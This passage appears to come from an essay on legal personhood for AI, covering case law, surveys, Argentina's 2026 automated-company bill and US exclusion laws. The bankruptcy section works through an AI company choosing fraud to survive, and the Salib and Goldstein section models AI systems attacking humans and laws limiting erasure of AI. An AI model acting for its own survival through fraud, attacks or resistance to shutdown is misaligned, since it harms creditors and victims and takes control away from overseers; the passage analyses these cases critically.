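Solaiman's examples also raise problems. Courts in India treat some Hindu idols as legal persons, and he accepts that there are justifications for this. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal let a ruined temple from southern India sue in London for the return of a looted bronze statue of the god Shiva. Neither the temple nor the statue knew its rights, and people acted for them, as managers do for a company.

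The test works much better for the active parts of legal personhood. Before making a robot liable for damage, a legislator should ask whether it can follow a court order and whether a court can enforce one. Ella does not have to pass this test because nobody expects her to pay damages.

### What Bland had and the robot lacks

The law had reasons to protect Bland and Walter, the man who wanted a pear tree, even though neither was aware of anything. Clara needs at least one of those reasons to apply to the robot.

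Both men had once cared about things. Feinberg's account of the interests of the dead depends on this, and Hoffmann's account of Bland's dignity depended on it in part. Ruth's robot has six years of records but never cared about anything in them, so its memory is more like Ruth's diary than a life of its own. Erasing that memory might wrong Ruth, who told the robot her secrets and may want to keep the record. Clara could reasonably compare a robot to Bland if it had been conscious until a fault destroyed its capacity for consciousness.

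Doctors treat a patient who has just fallen into a coma because she may wake up. A robot seems even easier to revive, since an engineer can restart one that has been in a cupboard for years, but Ruth's robot would feel nothing after the restart, just as it felt nothing before. Clara might reply that a future update could make it conscious. But that update would give the robot interests for the first time, whereas a patient who recovers returns to her own friends and plans. If anyone owed the robot that update, they would seem to owe it to every other suitable computer too.

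A human being who has never been conscious and never will be is a harder case for Daniel. Theresa Ann Campo Pearson was born in Florida in March 1992 with a working brain stem but without the upper parts of her brain. Her parents asked the courts to declare her dead so that surgeons could give her organs to other babies. A judge refused, and she died after nine days. Florida's highest court later confirmed that a child in her condition is legally alive while her heart beats and she breathes.

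Theresa had no wishes, past or present, and no chance of gaining awareness. The people closest to her wanted surgeons to use her organs, so their feelings do not explain the ruling either. The courts protected her because she was a living human being. Her case is therefore the best evidence for Clara's second step, but it helps robots the least of the human cases, because it depends on the one ground that no robot can share. If McMahan is right that species does not matter in itself, that removes a reason to protect Theresa without providing a reason to protect robots.

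The practical case for including every human being was that a firm rule prevents abuse, but an equally simple rule for machines would be hard to write. A rule that covered all machines would include lifts and washing machines, while a narrower rule would need a test of which machines qualify. Clara could instead argue for caution, since some patients who seem unresponsive are aware. This is a serious argument when nobody knows whether a robot is aware, but it concedes that awareness matters, because it relies on the chance that the robot is aware.

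The human cases apply more easily to Ruth's feelings. She would be upset to lose the robot, just as relatives are upset when somebody mistreats a body. The law could give her a right to keep the robot, even if Daniel had paid for it. Leshem's idea that dead bodies are quasi-persons also suggests that if Ruth died and the robot contained recordings of her voice, people might owe it some respect as part of what remained of her. On the fictionalist reading of Leshem's account, though, the interests would be Ruth's and not the robot's.

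A representative also could not simply take the robot's requests as its own wishes, because whoever controls its software controls what it says. The robot can clearly ask Daniel not to erase it, which is more than Saikewicz's judges had to go on, or than many supporters have under Article 12. But Daniel could install an update that makes the robot ask him to sell it instead. Clara would need a reason to count the earlier request as the robot's own wish and the later one as Daniel's interference.

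Her best reply is that a desire need not be a feeling. Boonin holds that frustrating a desire can do harm even if the harm is never felt. If a desire is just an inner state that steers behaviour towards a goal, a robot without feelings could have desires, and Daniel could harm it by frustrating them. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents already have beliefs and desires, and that they may have wellbeing without being conscious. If they are right, Ruth's robot might have something for rights to protect.

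The case of the dead gives this theory little support, however. Walter felt the wish for his pear tree, even though he never felt its loss. His case suggests that a person can be harmed without experiencing the harm, but not that something that has never experienced anything can be harmed. A defender of unfelt desires must also explain why missing a goal is bad for a robot but not for a thermostat. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that a thermostat has no beliefs or plans, but a sceptic will ask why having beliefs and plans would make failure bad *for* the machine.

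### A comatose patient, a debtor and an estate

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) applies the bundle theory to AI systems and concludes that only an AI system that is valuable for its own sake could be a purely passive legal person, like an infant or a comatose patient. Any other AI system could be a legal person only by bearing duties or performing legal acts, such as making contracts.

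Even an AI system that mattered for its own sake would not become a legal person just by having a right. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids cruelty to household robots because people believe the robots feel pain. If the robots do matter for their own sake, the act gives them rights on the interest theory but leaves them in much the same legal position as animals. They would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them any longer and the law treated an attempt to switch one off as attempted homicide.

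An AI system that feels nothing could still make contracts, because the other party only needs to be able to rely on it to adjust its behaviour to what it has signed. The degree of its legal independence could also vary. Kurki compares such a system with a teenager whose savings are separate from her father's, so his creditors cannot take them, although he can supervise how she spends them. A bank's trading software has no such independence, since it uses the bank's money and every trade it makes is the bank's trade.

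At the other extreme, Kurki discusses a scheme by the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern. Someone founds a company, signs an agreement that leaves all its decisions to an AI system, and then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Kurki does not claim that the scheme works under American law, but thinks the AI system would be a legal person if it did. He thinks this would hold even if the system used the company in ways that harmed everyone, though the law would then probably be making a moral mistake by protecting it.

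Kurki's result helps sort proposals, but it does not quite answer Clara. She can ask why Bland, who was aware of nothing, was valuable for his own sake when an equally unaware robot is not. Kurki does not try to settle what gives an AI system such value. Unless Clara can defend her appeal to unfelt desires, the only answers still seem to be Bland's past and his membership of the human community, and the robot has neither.

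If the court accepted Clara's argument anyway, it would give the robot the legal position of a comatose patient, who has many rights and cannot do anything that would make her liable. This is almost the reverse of what the European Parliament had in mind, which was an electronic person with a duty to pay for damage and no stated rights. Jonas, the pedestrian whose knee a delivery robot crushed, would gain nothing from a rule against switching the robot off.

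The estate that Walter left behind is a closer parallel, as the table shows.

| | Comatose patient | Electronic person, as Parliament described it | Dead person's estate in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected for its own sake | Yes | No | No |
| Debts | Her old debts continue | It owes compensation for damage it causes | The executor pays the dead person's debts from it |
| Money available | All her property | Possibly a fund or insurance | Whatever the dead person left |
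| Who manages the money | A representative | Not specified | The executor |
| How long it lasts | Until she dies | Not specified | Until the executor has distributed it |

If the robot's fund were too small, Jonas would have to accept a loss, like the creditors of someone who dies insolvent. An estate or a fund can be useful to creditors without being aware of anything. But the robot's fund would need refilling, because a working robot can injure somebody new every week, while an executor mostly settles old debts and then closes the estate. English law handles estates without making them legal persons, which suggests that a robot's fund could work without making the robot one.

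Ships are another precedent. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the seizure of the *Malek Adhel*, which had been used for piracy without its owners' knowledge. As Stone recounts, Justice Story quoted an earlier judgment that described such an offence as one "committed by the vessel". The ruling didn't require anyone to believe that the ship had guilty thoughts or interests of its own. Estates and ships show that the law can collect money from something unaware, up to the value of its assets. They provide some support for treating an electronic person as a debtor, but none for a robot's right to go on existing.

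A robot may be better suited to the role of Walter's executor than to Walter's own position. Kurki imagines a foundation that preserves an old manuscript, with a single AI system doing all the work. As the foundation's administrator, the system could hold claim-rights, such as a right against interference with its work, even if it had no personal stake in the manuscript. If the foundation replaced it with a newer system after five years, the old one would lose those rights. An AI executor of Walter's estate could similarly have a right to collect what people owed him, but that right would come with the job, so it would not prevent anyone from switching the system off when the job was done.

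### What American courts have looked for

Courts have not generally required artificial persons to be aware either. In 2021 the legal scholar Nadia Banteka published a study of the conditions US courts have used since 1809 to decide whether an artificial entity is a legal person. She searched for terms such as "legal person" and "juridical entities", and excluded disputes about foetuses and abortion. This left 53 cases, ten from the US Supreme Court. She sorted the reasons given in each case under 32 headings.

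In 47% of the cases, courts mentioned a statute that granted personhood, and in 40% they mentioned the entity's right to sue and be sued. In 15% they read personhood into a statute that did not expressly mention the entity. They considered similarity to a natural person in only 6% of the cases and autonomy in a single case (2%). They almost never mentioned intelligence or awareness, which academics writing about AI often discuss.

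These figures support Clara's second step, but only for artificial entities. Banteka deliberately left out disputes about biological entities, so her count doesn't cover people like Bland. The figures also don't show that the courts thought awareness irrelevant, because the question hardly arises when the entity is a railway company. Several courts, especially lower state courts, considered whether the entity was made up of individuals. A company's shareholders and managers have interests even if the company feels nothing, but a robot need not be made up of people at all.

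Banteka points out that some of the courts' reasons are circular. Legal personhood gives an entity the right to sue, yet courts also treat that right as evidence that the entity is already a person. She concludes that the case law does not support personhood for AI systems and should make legislators hesitate. Her count of cases is a good reason for judges not to grant personhood on their own, but a weaker reason for legislators to hesitate, since the most common reason courts gave in her sample was that a legislature had decided the matter.

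### What people think of robot rights

Examples of existing right-holders seem to influence ordinary people too. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 Americans online about eleven rights for future robots and AI programs. Participants rated each right from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). They then read one of four sets of cards, which took about a minute and a half on average, and rated the rights again.

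| Right | Average rating before the cards | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Making contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
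| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Owning assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Participants were most opposed to letting robots own assets, which an electronic person would need in order to pay for damage. They supported only protection from cruelty, the right closest to Darling's proposal for social robots. That support fell when the statement said explicitly that robots should have a *right* against cruel treatment. Lima and colleagues infer that people object to cruelty towards robots but do not think a right is a reasonable way to prevent it.

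The most persuasive cards gave examples of non-human entities that already have rights, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River. They raised the average rating by 0.41 points, an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Cards explaining that a legal person need not be human had an effect of 0.28, and cards about scholars' disagreements over the requirements had an effect of 0.14. Examples of humans with fewer rights than others had the smallest effect, 0.13.

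The last figure is limited evidence because the experiment did not test how people respond to the dead or to comatose patients. Its human examples were women, slaves and children, all of whom are aware. The comparison does suggest that a company is a more persuasive precedent for robots than a human being. But the cards about non-human entities also stated that companies can sue and make contracts, and support for those two rights rose more than support for any other, so participants may simply have learned what the law already allows.

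The experiment had other limits. Every participant read cards that were somewhat favourable to robot rights, and no comparison group read nothing or read the case against, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. The change was also modest. On average, participants still opposed the ten rights they had opposed at the start, and only about 17% of those who had been against robot rights overall were in favour afterwards. In a smaller survey, 164 people chosen to represent the US population by gender, age and region ranked the rights in a similar order.

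Later surveys have asked about AI systems that *can* feel, and many people are reluctant to grant legal rights even to these. In 2021 Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 American adults to compare AI systems capable of pleasure and pain with eight other groups, including animals, companies, the environment and people who will live in the far future. Only about a third thought such AI systems should be legal persons in at least some cases, the lowest figure for any group. Participants also wanted to protect them less than every other group except companies. Most participants evidently did not think the ability to suffer was enough for legal personhood, and they cannot have thought it was necessary either if they were more willing to grant personhood to companies.

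Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues surveyed a total of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI systems would deserve respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for them, and 69% wanted to ban sentient AI. In 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues put similar questions to 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

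People are more willing to hold machines responsible. In two studies with 3,559 participants, published by Gabriel Lima and colleagues in 2021, people wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, though they did not think the agents had mental states and doubted that punishment would deter them. Participants were also unwilling to let the agents own anything, which would leave an agent unable to pay a fine.

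## Designs for a limited legal status for AI since 2017

An AI system that owns nothing can still have a legal role if someone else pays for its mistakes. Some designs since 2017 give AI systems a more limited legal status than the European Parliament had in mind for electronic persons, and others give them a much broader one. The designs differ mainly in what the AI system may do, who holds the money for compensation, who answers in court and who bears the loss if the money runs out.

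### A buyer who owns nothing

Suppose Nina runs a bakery in Hamburg and uses an AI system to buy flour. The system compares prices, negotiates with suppliers and places orders without her approving each one. One night it orders forty tonnes because the price is low and it predicts a bad harvest. This raises the question of who made the contract.

Traditionally, the order counts as Nina's own declaration, because the software is a tool, like a telephone. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner thinks this has become a fiction, since Nina knew nothing about the order and nobody could have predicted it. In a 2018 article, *Digital Personhood?*, he proposed treating such software as her representative. The software would make the decision, and the contract would bind Nina as long as the order was within the authority she had given the software.

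For this, the software needs partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit* in German law), which lets an entity take part in some legal relationships but not others. The idea is much older than AI. In Germany, full legal capacity begins only at birth, but an unborn child can inherit from a grandfather who dies before her birth if she is later born alive. In 2001 Germany's highest civil court held that an ordinary partnership could sue and owe money in its own name without being a juristic person.

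Teubner's AI system could represent somebody, but it would own no property and owe no money. German law already lets a ten-year-old make a contract on an adult's behalf, because the contract binds the adult and not the child. Orders that exceed the system's instructions are harder to deal with. A human representative who oversteps her authority normally has to compensate the other party, but the software would have no money to do this, so a legislator would have to decide whether the person it represents or the supplier bears the loss.

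Teubner would deal with accidents in a similar way. The operator of a delivery robot would be liable for its wrongful decisions, roughly as an employer is liable for an employee's. German employers can often avoid liability by proving that they chose and supervised the employee carefully, but Teubner would not give robot operators this defence. Jonas, the pedestrian with the crushed knee, could then claim against everything the operator owned.

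Jonas would first have to show that the robot had decided wrongly. Teubner prefers this to the strict liability that applies to dangerous things, because the risk he has in mind comes from decisions rather than physical danger. But courts would then face the familiar difficulty of setting a standard of care for robots, and Jonas would get nothing if the robot that hit him had met it. In a 2021 book, Teubner and Anna Beckers added a proposal for collective funds to cover harm from many interacting systems, where nobody can identify the decision that caused it.

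Teubner thought full legal personhood for software went too far, because the software acts in the interests of people and companies rather than its own. This is a good reason to give Nina's system no property, but it would not apply to a system that pursued its own goals.

Mocanu (2022) argues in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* that partial legal capacity makes sense only under Kurki's bundle theory. If a single right or duty were enough to make something a legal person, Nina's system would have to be either a person or a thing. Under the bundle theory, it can have one active incident and lack the rest. Mocanu calls her version a "gradient theory", in which legal personhood comes in degrees.

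She mentions two advantages of giving AI systems some personhood. An AI system's status could vary between contract law, accident law and other branches of law, according to what each requires. A victim could also deal with one AI system instead of a chain of companies, the convenience Bertolini and Episcopo had in mind. She criticises the European Parliament's 2020 plan to make operators strictly liable only for high-risk systems. She finds it odd to weaken liability when operators are losing control of their machines.

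That criticism is fair, but it supports stricter liability for operators at least as well as it supports a new status for machines. A gradient also leaves legislators to decide how far up the scale a delivery robot belongs and who should fund its debts. A new label can achieve little, as Mocanu's own example shows, since several European countries have declared that animals are not things but still treat them much like goods.

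### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern's scheme for a company without members, which Kurki used to test his theory of personhood, is meant to work without new law. Bayern relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose members can write most of its internal rules. Suppose Mary, the vet who traded as Mary Inc., sets up an LLC and signs an operating agreement that leaves its decisions to an AI system. She transfers money, and perhaps the AI system itself, to the company, then withdraws as its only member.

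If this works, the company can still own property, make contracts and sue. The AI system has no rights in its own name, but it controls everything the company has. Unlike Mary Inc., which had Mary behind it, this company has no human behind it.

The doubtful step in the scheme is the last member's withdrawal from the LLC. Under a model statute that many American states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, since the statute does not list it among those that members may not change. Matthew Scherer, another American legal scholar, doubts that courts would accept this reading. In a variant of the scheme, two companies own each other, so neither lacks a member. Several American states have since forbidden legal personhood for AI.

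If a robot belonging to such a company injured Jonas, he would know where to send his claim, because American companies must keep an agent in their home state to receive legal papers. He could collect whatever the company owned. If that didn't cover his claim, he would be worse off than the victim of an ordinary underfunded company, because courts pierce the veil to reach shareholders and this company has none. To recover more, Jonas would have to show that Mary herself had been careless or had set up the company to cheat its creditors.

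Lynn LoPucki, an American expert on company law, warned in a 2018 article that criminals would find companies controlled by algorithms useful. He also doubted that one state could stop these companies, because a company formed in a more permissive state can do business elsewhere.

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

Argentina's government wants to attract AI-run companies. President Javier Milei made the case in the *Financial Times* on 4 June 2026, in an article that Ámbito's *Sociedades dirigidas por la Inteligencia Artificial* says he wrote with his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* reports that the proposal is based on academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic.

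Milei compared his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credited with introducing limited liability. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that he also cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 California case. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose rules run as computer code, usually on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. The court held that a DAO could count as an ordinary partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. Milei wanted to protect investors from that liability.

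Milei's government had already sent Congress a bill on 29 May to replace the companies law of 1972. Two provisions of that bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), fit his phrase "non-human corporation".

Article 14 creates the automated company. A company of any type qualifies if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operations. It must declare this in its bylaws and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. If its AI systems harm somebody, the company pays from its own assets.

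Articles 258 to 265 create a separate type of company for DAOs. Members can hold their stakes as digital tokens, and code can make some or all of the company's decisions. The company must have at least one human legal representative. If anti-money-laundering rules require the DAO to register with the authorities, one of its representatives must also serve as compliance officer.

Press descriptions of the bill do not match this draft. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) states that a company could have no shareholders but that a human would remain "on the hook for its debts", and the draft supports neither claim.

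Article 1 requires a company to have one or more persons who contribute to it and share its profits and losses, and the bylaws must identify them. These persons can be other companies, so there may be several companies between it and the nearest human. However, the law does not provide for a memberless company like Bayern's. A DAO must likewise link every stake to an identified holder. If it removes this safeguard from its code, it is automatically dissolved once the change is registered.

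Under Article 262, the promoter who signs a DAO's founding document has unlimited liability for obligations that arise from forming and registering it, but only until the DAO is registered and takes over those obligations. The DAO alone pays for harm its code later causes, unless its human representative has done something wrong. Members of a DAO or an automated company normally risk only what they promised to contribute.

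Reports also disagree about who could sit on the board. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires, who read the version in the Senate as allowing boards of AI agents. Under Article 88 of the May draft, however, directors must be humans or juristic persons. If a company serves as a director, Article 92 requires it to appoint one human to do the job. Either the Senate received a different text, or the researchers read more into the bill than it says.

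The difference may matter less in practice than it seems. Article 102 lets directors use AI to make decisions if they remain responsible for configuring and supervising it. As long as nothing went wrong, a single director could approve whatever the system proposed and still comply with Article 88.

Suppose an automated company in Buenos Aires owned the robot that hit Jonas. He could collect what the company had. He could also sue a director who had carelessly set up or supervised the system, but Article 101 rules out strict liability for directors and does not make them guarantors of the company's debts. As a last resort, he could ask a court to disregard the company's separate personality under Article 3 if somebody had used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights. He would not have to prove intent to defraud, but courts must apply the rule narrowly. Article 14 requires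 neither insurance nor a compensation fund, the two parts of the European Parliament's list that would have helped Jonas most.

The draft would give the AI system itself no rights or duties. The company would be the legal person, as it is today, so the name "non-human corporation" overstates what the draft would do.

### Prison and bankruptcy

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari objected in the same newspaper. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he argued that executives who break the law can go to prison but an AI system cannot, so it might take risks and exploit loopholes without that deterrent. He warned that a country could end up with rich and politically influential companies for whose actions no human was directly responsible. He also reminded Milei that the Dutch East India Company burned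 down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. His objection applies to Milei's language but not to the May draft, which gives AI agents no standing.

Milei answered on 18 June in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). He mainly argued that a legal person has its own assets, which victims can claim. If companies run by AI are riskier than others, he reasoned, it is more important to know which assets back them. He would much rather victims could claim such assets than have "no protection at all".

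The argument holds for software that nobody owns. But most AI systems have an owner or operator, and Argentina's civil code already makes the owner and the keeper of a dangerous thing liable without fault. Without an automated company, Jonas could therefore usually claim against whoever owns or runs the robot. He would be worse off if the company had less money than they did, as he would be with an underfunded electronic person.

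Milei also thought Harari had contradicted himself. Harari had argued that AI systems could not fear prison, but also that bankruptcy would be like death for them and they would do anything to avoid it. Milei concluded that AI companies would probably take fewer risks than humans and stay within the law.

The threat of prison can deter a profitable crime, while the threat of bankruptcy deters losses and may make crime more attractive. Suppose an automated company has $400,000 and must repay $1 million next month. If it closes down honestly, its creditors share the $400,000. If it instead tries a fraud with a 10% chance of bringing in enough to repay the whole debt and a 90% chance of losing everything, they recover an average of $100,000 (10% × $1 million). A system that prioritized the company's survival above all else would choose the fraud, since honesty means certain bankruptcy. Human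 managers are sometimes tempted in the same way, but they also face the threat of prison.

Bankruptcy might not be like death for an AI system either. The researchers in Buenos Aires point out that people can copy such systems and run them in several places at once. A court could dissolve one company while the same software went on running another.

Milei could have given Harari a better answer from the May draft. An automated company would still have a human director, or a human acting for a corporate director, and prosecutors could charge that person if she took part in a crime. This would not help much if she did not know what the system was doing.

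Milei was more convincing about the Dutch East India Company. The Dutch state had given it the power to govern territory, use military force and make treaties, and nobody proposes to give automated companies similar powers. He also predicted that AI would make it easier to start a business, so companies would become smaller and less powerful. That may happen, but one owner could also control thousands of small automated companies.

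### The bill in the Senate

Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to think AI would be less safe than a human. He admitted nobody knew whether the plan would work, but thought it was worth trying. Alan Daitch, an Argentine technology entrepreneur, called the argument with Harari a "false debate", because humans would still ultimately be responsible for the algorithm's mistakes.

Many others were hostile. Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports that a judge and a prosecutor warned the Senate that the law can hold nobody responsible unless it can identify a human being. This is a serious point about crime, but it is too strong for compensation, since a company can owe damages even if nobody knows which employee was at fault. Argentina's main industrial association, the UIA, asked the Senate to drop both automated companies and DAOs.

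More than thirty civil society organisations made the same request in a letter to Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* quotes Micaela Sánchez Malcolm, a former official from one of these groups, who fears that nobody would be responsible if a company ran out of money or committed a crime. Hugo Delboy, a technical specialist whom Ámbito interviewed, suggested liability insurance, audits and a way to disconnect the AI agents. His proposal would help Jonas more than requiring a human representative, who may have no money either.

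Bullrich announced in August that the government's senators would amend the bill to require responsible humans in automated companies. No such amendment had appeared when the organisations wrote to her. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title includes human responsibility.

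As of early December 2026, the government's companies bill is not law. Milei has called Congress into extraordinary sessions from 1 to 31 December, and El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) explains that both houses may consider only the matters on his list. The eleven-item list in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) omits the companies bill. Unless Milei adds it, senators will have to wait for the next ordinary session, which begins in March. Under the May draft, the law would take effect 180 days after publication.

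### Letting AI systems keep what they earn

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, which first appeared in 2024, gives a more careful defence of Milei's idea that an AI system with something to lose will behave better. In it, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that future AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They do not propose a right to vote. Their argument is about human safety, so it does not depend on whether the systems feel anything.

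Salib and Goldstein consider capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. Humans can switch off or retrain such a system, and it may be able to harm them first, so each side has a reason to strike early. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the humans' payoff first in each pair.

| | AI system leaves humans alone | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave the AI system alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
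| Humans attack the AI system | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI system stays peaceful, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI system, so each side gets 1, though each would get 3 if neither attacked.

Now suppose peace allows them to trade, and future trade is worth *V* to each side. Peace then gives each of them 3 + *V*, while attacking a peaceful partner still gives 5 and ends the trade. If *V* is more than 2, neither side gains by attacking a partner that it expects to stay peaceful. But an AI system will not value future trade if its owner can take everything it earns or its customers can refuse to pay, so Salib and Goldstein want it to be able to own property and enforce contracts.

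Trade makes peace possible in this example but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, which gives it a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Small deals that both sides honour could gradually build trust, but *V* might not stay large. An AI system that is better than humans at everything can still gain from trade, just as a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. However, if the system could cheaply copy itself, its time would be less scarce and it would need humans less. It could also spend its earnings on the means to win a conflict, which would raise the payoff from attacking.

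The design may also need to include more rights than Salib and Goldstein start with. If Daniel may erase his mother's robot whenever he likes, the robot cannot count on any future earnings. To give the robot a reason to cooperate, the law might have to restrict erasure, which would make it harder for humans to shut down a system that proved dangerous.

If such a system injured Jonas, he could sue it directly and collect from its earnings. If they didn't cover his losses, he would bear the rest, unless the law also required insurance or made the system's developer liable.

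### Object, company or human being

Alexander and colleagues compare three ways of treating future AI systems by how well each would keep the law coherent, meaning free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions. AI systems could remain objects, become "fictional persons" like companies, or become "non-fictional persons" like human beings. Alexander and colleagues say that the law creates fictional persons but only recognises non-fictional ones.

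Suppose Ruth wants to leave her flat to her companion robot. If the robot is an object, it cannot inherit. If the law attaches a fictional person to it, an organisation inherits the flat, and people run that organisation on the robot's behalf. Alexander and colleagues interpret the personhood of rivers this way. If a legislature abolished the legal person associated with a river, the river would still exist.

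If the robot is a non-fictional person, it inherits the flat itself. It would also have a legal identity, which for humans begins with the registration of a birth and ends with a death certificate. That identity would bring basic rights, such as life, due process and freedom from slavery, which a legislature may not simply take back. Daniel could no longer own or erase the robot.

According to the paper, treating the AI systems of 2025 as objects is adequate. For some advanced and clearly individual systems of the future, it tentatively favours non-fictional personhood. It predicts that people will marry such systems, leave them money or try to set them free, and that treating them as objects would then produce more and more awkward exceptions. Fictional personhood would solve some of these problems but create others. Unlike Teubner and Mocanu, the paper also predicts that hybrids of the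 three categories will fail.

Their case against hybrids is not very convincing, since existing law contains many of them. German partnerships had partial capacity without being juristic persons, and American law places corpses somewhere between persons and things. Courts have worked with these arrangements, untidy as they are. Coherence is also a doubtful guide to whether a machine should have a right to life, because a consistent rule could still protect nobody, if it forbade erasing Ruth's robot and the robot felt nothing, or be cruel, if it classed the robot as an object and the robot could suffer.

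The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was more cautious in its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. It made no proposals but raised legal personality for AI as a radical way to deal with harm for which nobody is liable. It suggested that current systems might not be advanced enough, but that AI was developing so quickly that people should start discussing the option. *From Slaves to Synths?* argues that legal systems should reject that option for now.

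The last table compares the designs. A ward is a person whose affairs a guardian manages, like the baby Ella or a patient in a coma.

| Design | Rights and duties of the AI system | Who holds the assets | Who represents it | Who bears the loss when the assets run out | Company, estate or ward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teubner's partial legal capacity | Can make contracts for its user; owes nothing itself | The user | The user answers in court | The victim, unless a collective fund pays | None; closer to an employee |
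| Graded personhood | Vary with its place on the scale | Depends on its rights | Depends on its rights | Depends on the liability rules | Could resemble any of them |
| Bayern's company without members | None in its own name; controls the company | The company | The AI system decides for the company; an agent receives legal papers | The victim, unless the founder did something wrong | A company in form, but like an estate without an heir |
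| Argentina's automated company (May draft) | None; runs the ordinary business | The company | A human acts for the company, as director or for a corporate director | The victim, unless a director was at fault or a court disregards the company | Company |
| Argentina's DAO (May draft) | None; its code can take decisions | The DAO | A human legal representative acts for the DAO | The victim, unless the representative did something wrong | Company |
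| Salib and Goldstein's private-law rights | Can own, make contracts and sue; others can sue it | The AI system | The AI system itself | The victim, unless someone has insured it | Company |
| AI as a fictional person | Belong to an organisation attached to it | The organisation | The people who run the organisation | The victim, unless those people are liable | Company |
| AI as a non-fictional person | Basic rights like those of a human being | The AI system | Itself, or a guardian | The victim, as with an insolvent human | Ward, if it needs a guardian |

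## Laws that forbid legal personhood for AI

A judge in Utah could not adopt any of these designs that made the AI system itself a legal person, because Utah has an exclusion law, a statute that forbids recognising AI systems as legal persons. According to the AI Frontiers commentary *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (1 September 2026), legislators had introduced such bills in 12 American states since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted one.

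No American court has recognised an AI system as a person, so these laws took nothing away from any machine. They restrict future decisions, chiefly those of judges, who develop part of the law in common-law countries and might someday decide that a machine can sue or own property. The laws restrain legislatures much less, because a later legislature can repeal them.

Suppose Ruth's nursing home is in Utah, and Clara asks a court there to make her the guardian of Ruth's companion robot. Daniel's lawyer would only have to cite the state's exclusion law, and evidence about what the robot feels would make no difference. Without that law, the judge would probably still refuse, but she would have to explain why, and a higher court might disagree.

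### The four laws

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces Idaho's law to a bill that Tammy Nichols, a Republican representative, introduced in February 2022. That bill denied personhood to "animals", which include humans, and to "inanimate objects", which arguably include companies. Nichols soon introduced a corrected bill, which the governor signed on 31 March. Under this law, environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". A second sentence, printed in Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), preserves the status of cities, companies and other bodies that Idaho recognised as legal persons before 1 July 2022.

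The Idaho law does not define personhood. If a single right makes something a person, the law forbids giving an AI system any right. On Kurki's bundle theory, it would forbid only a large collection of rights and duties, and nobody could say exactly how large.

North Dakota's 2023 bill originally went further than Idaho's and would have denied personhood even to corporations and government bodies. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. The definition leaves out AI, but Liebman points out that it does not forbid anyone from granting personhood. AI Frontiers still counts it as a ban.

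Utah's law, which the governor signed in March 2024, is the most thorough. It forbids any "governmental entity" to grant or recognise legal personhood for an AI system. The term covers courts, the legislature, local governments, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. The ban also covers animals, plants, land, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects. The law also defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other kind of person, so an AI system cannot have the status of a human being or a company.

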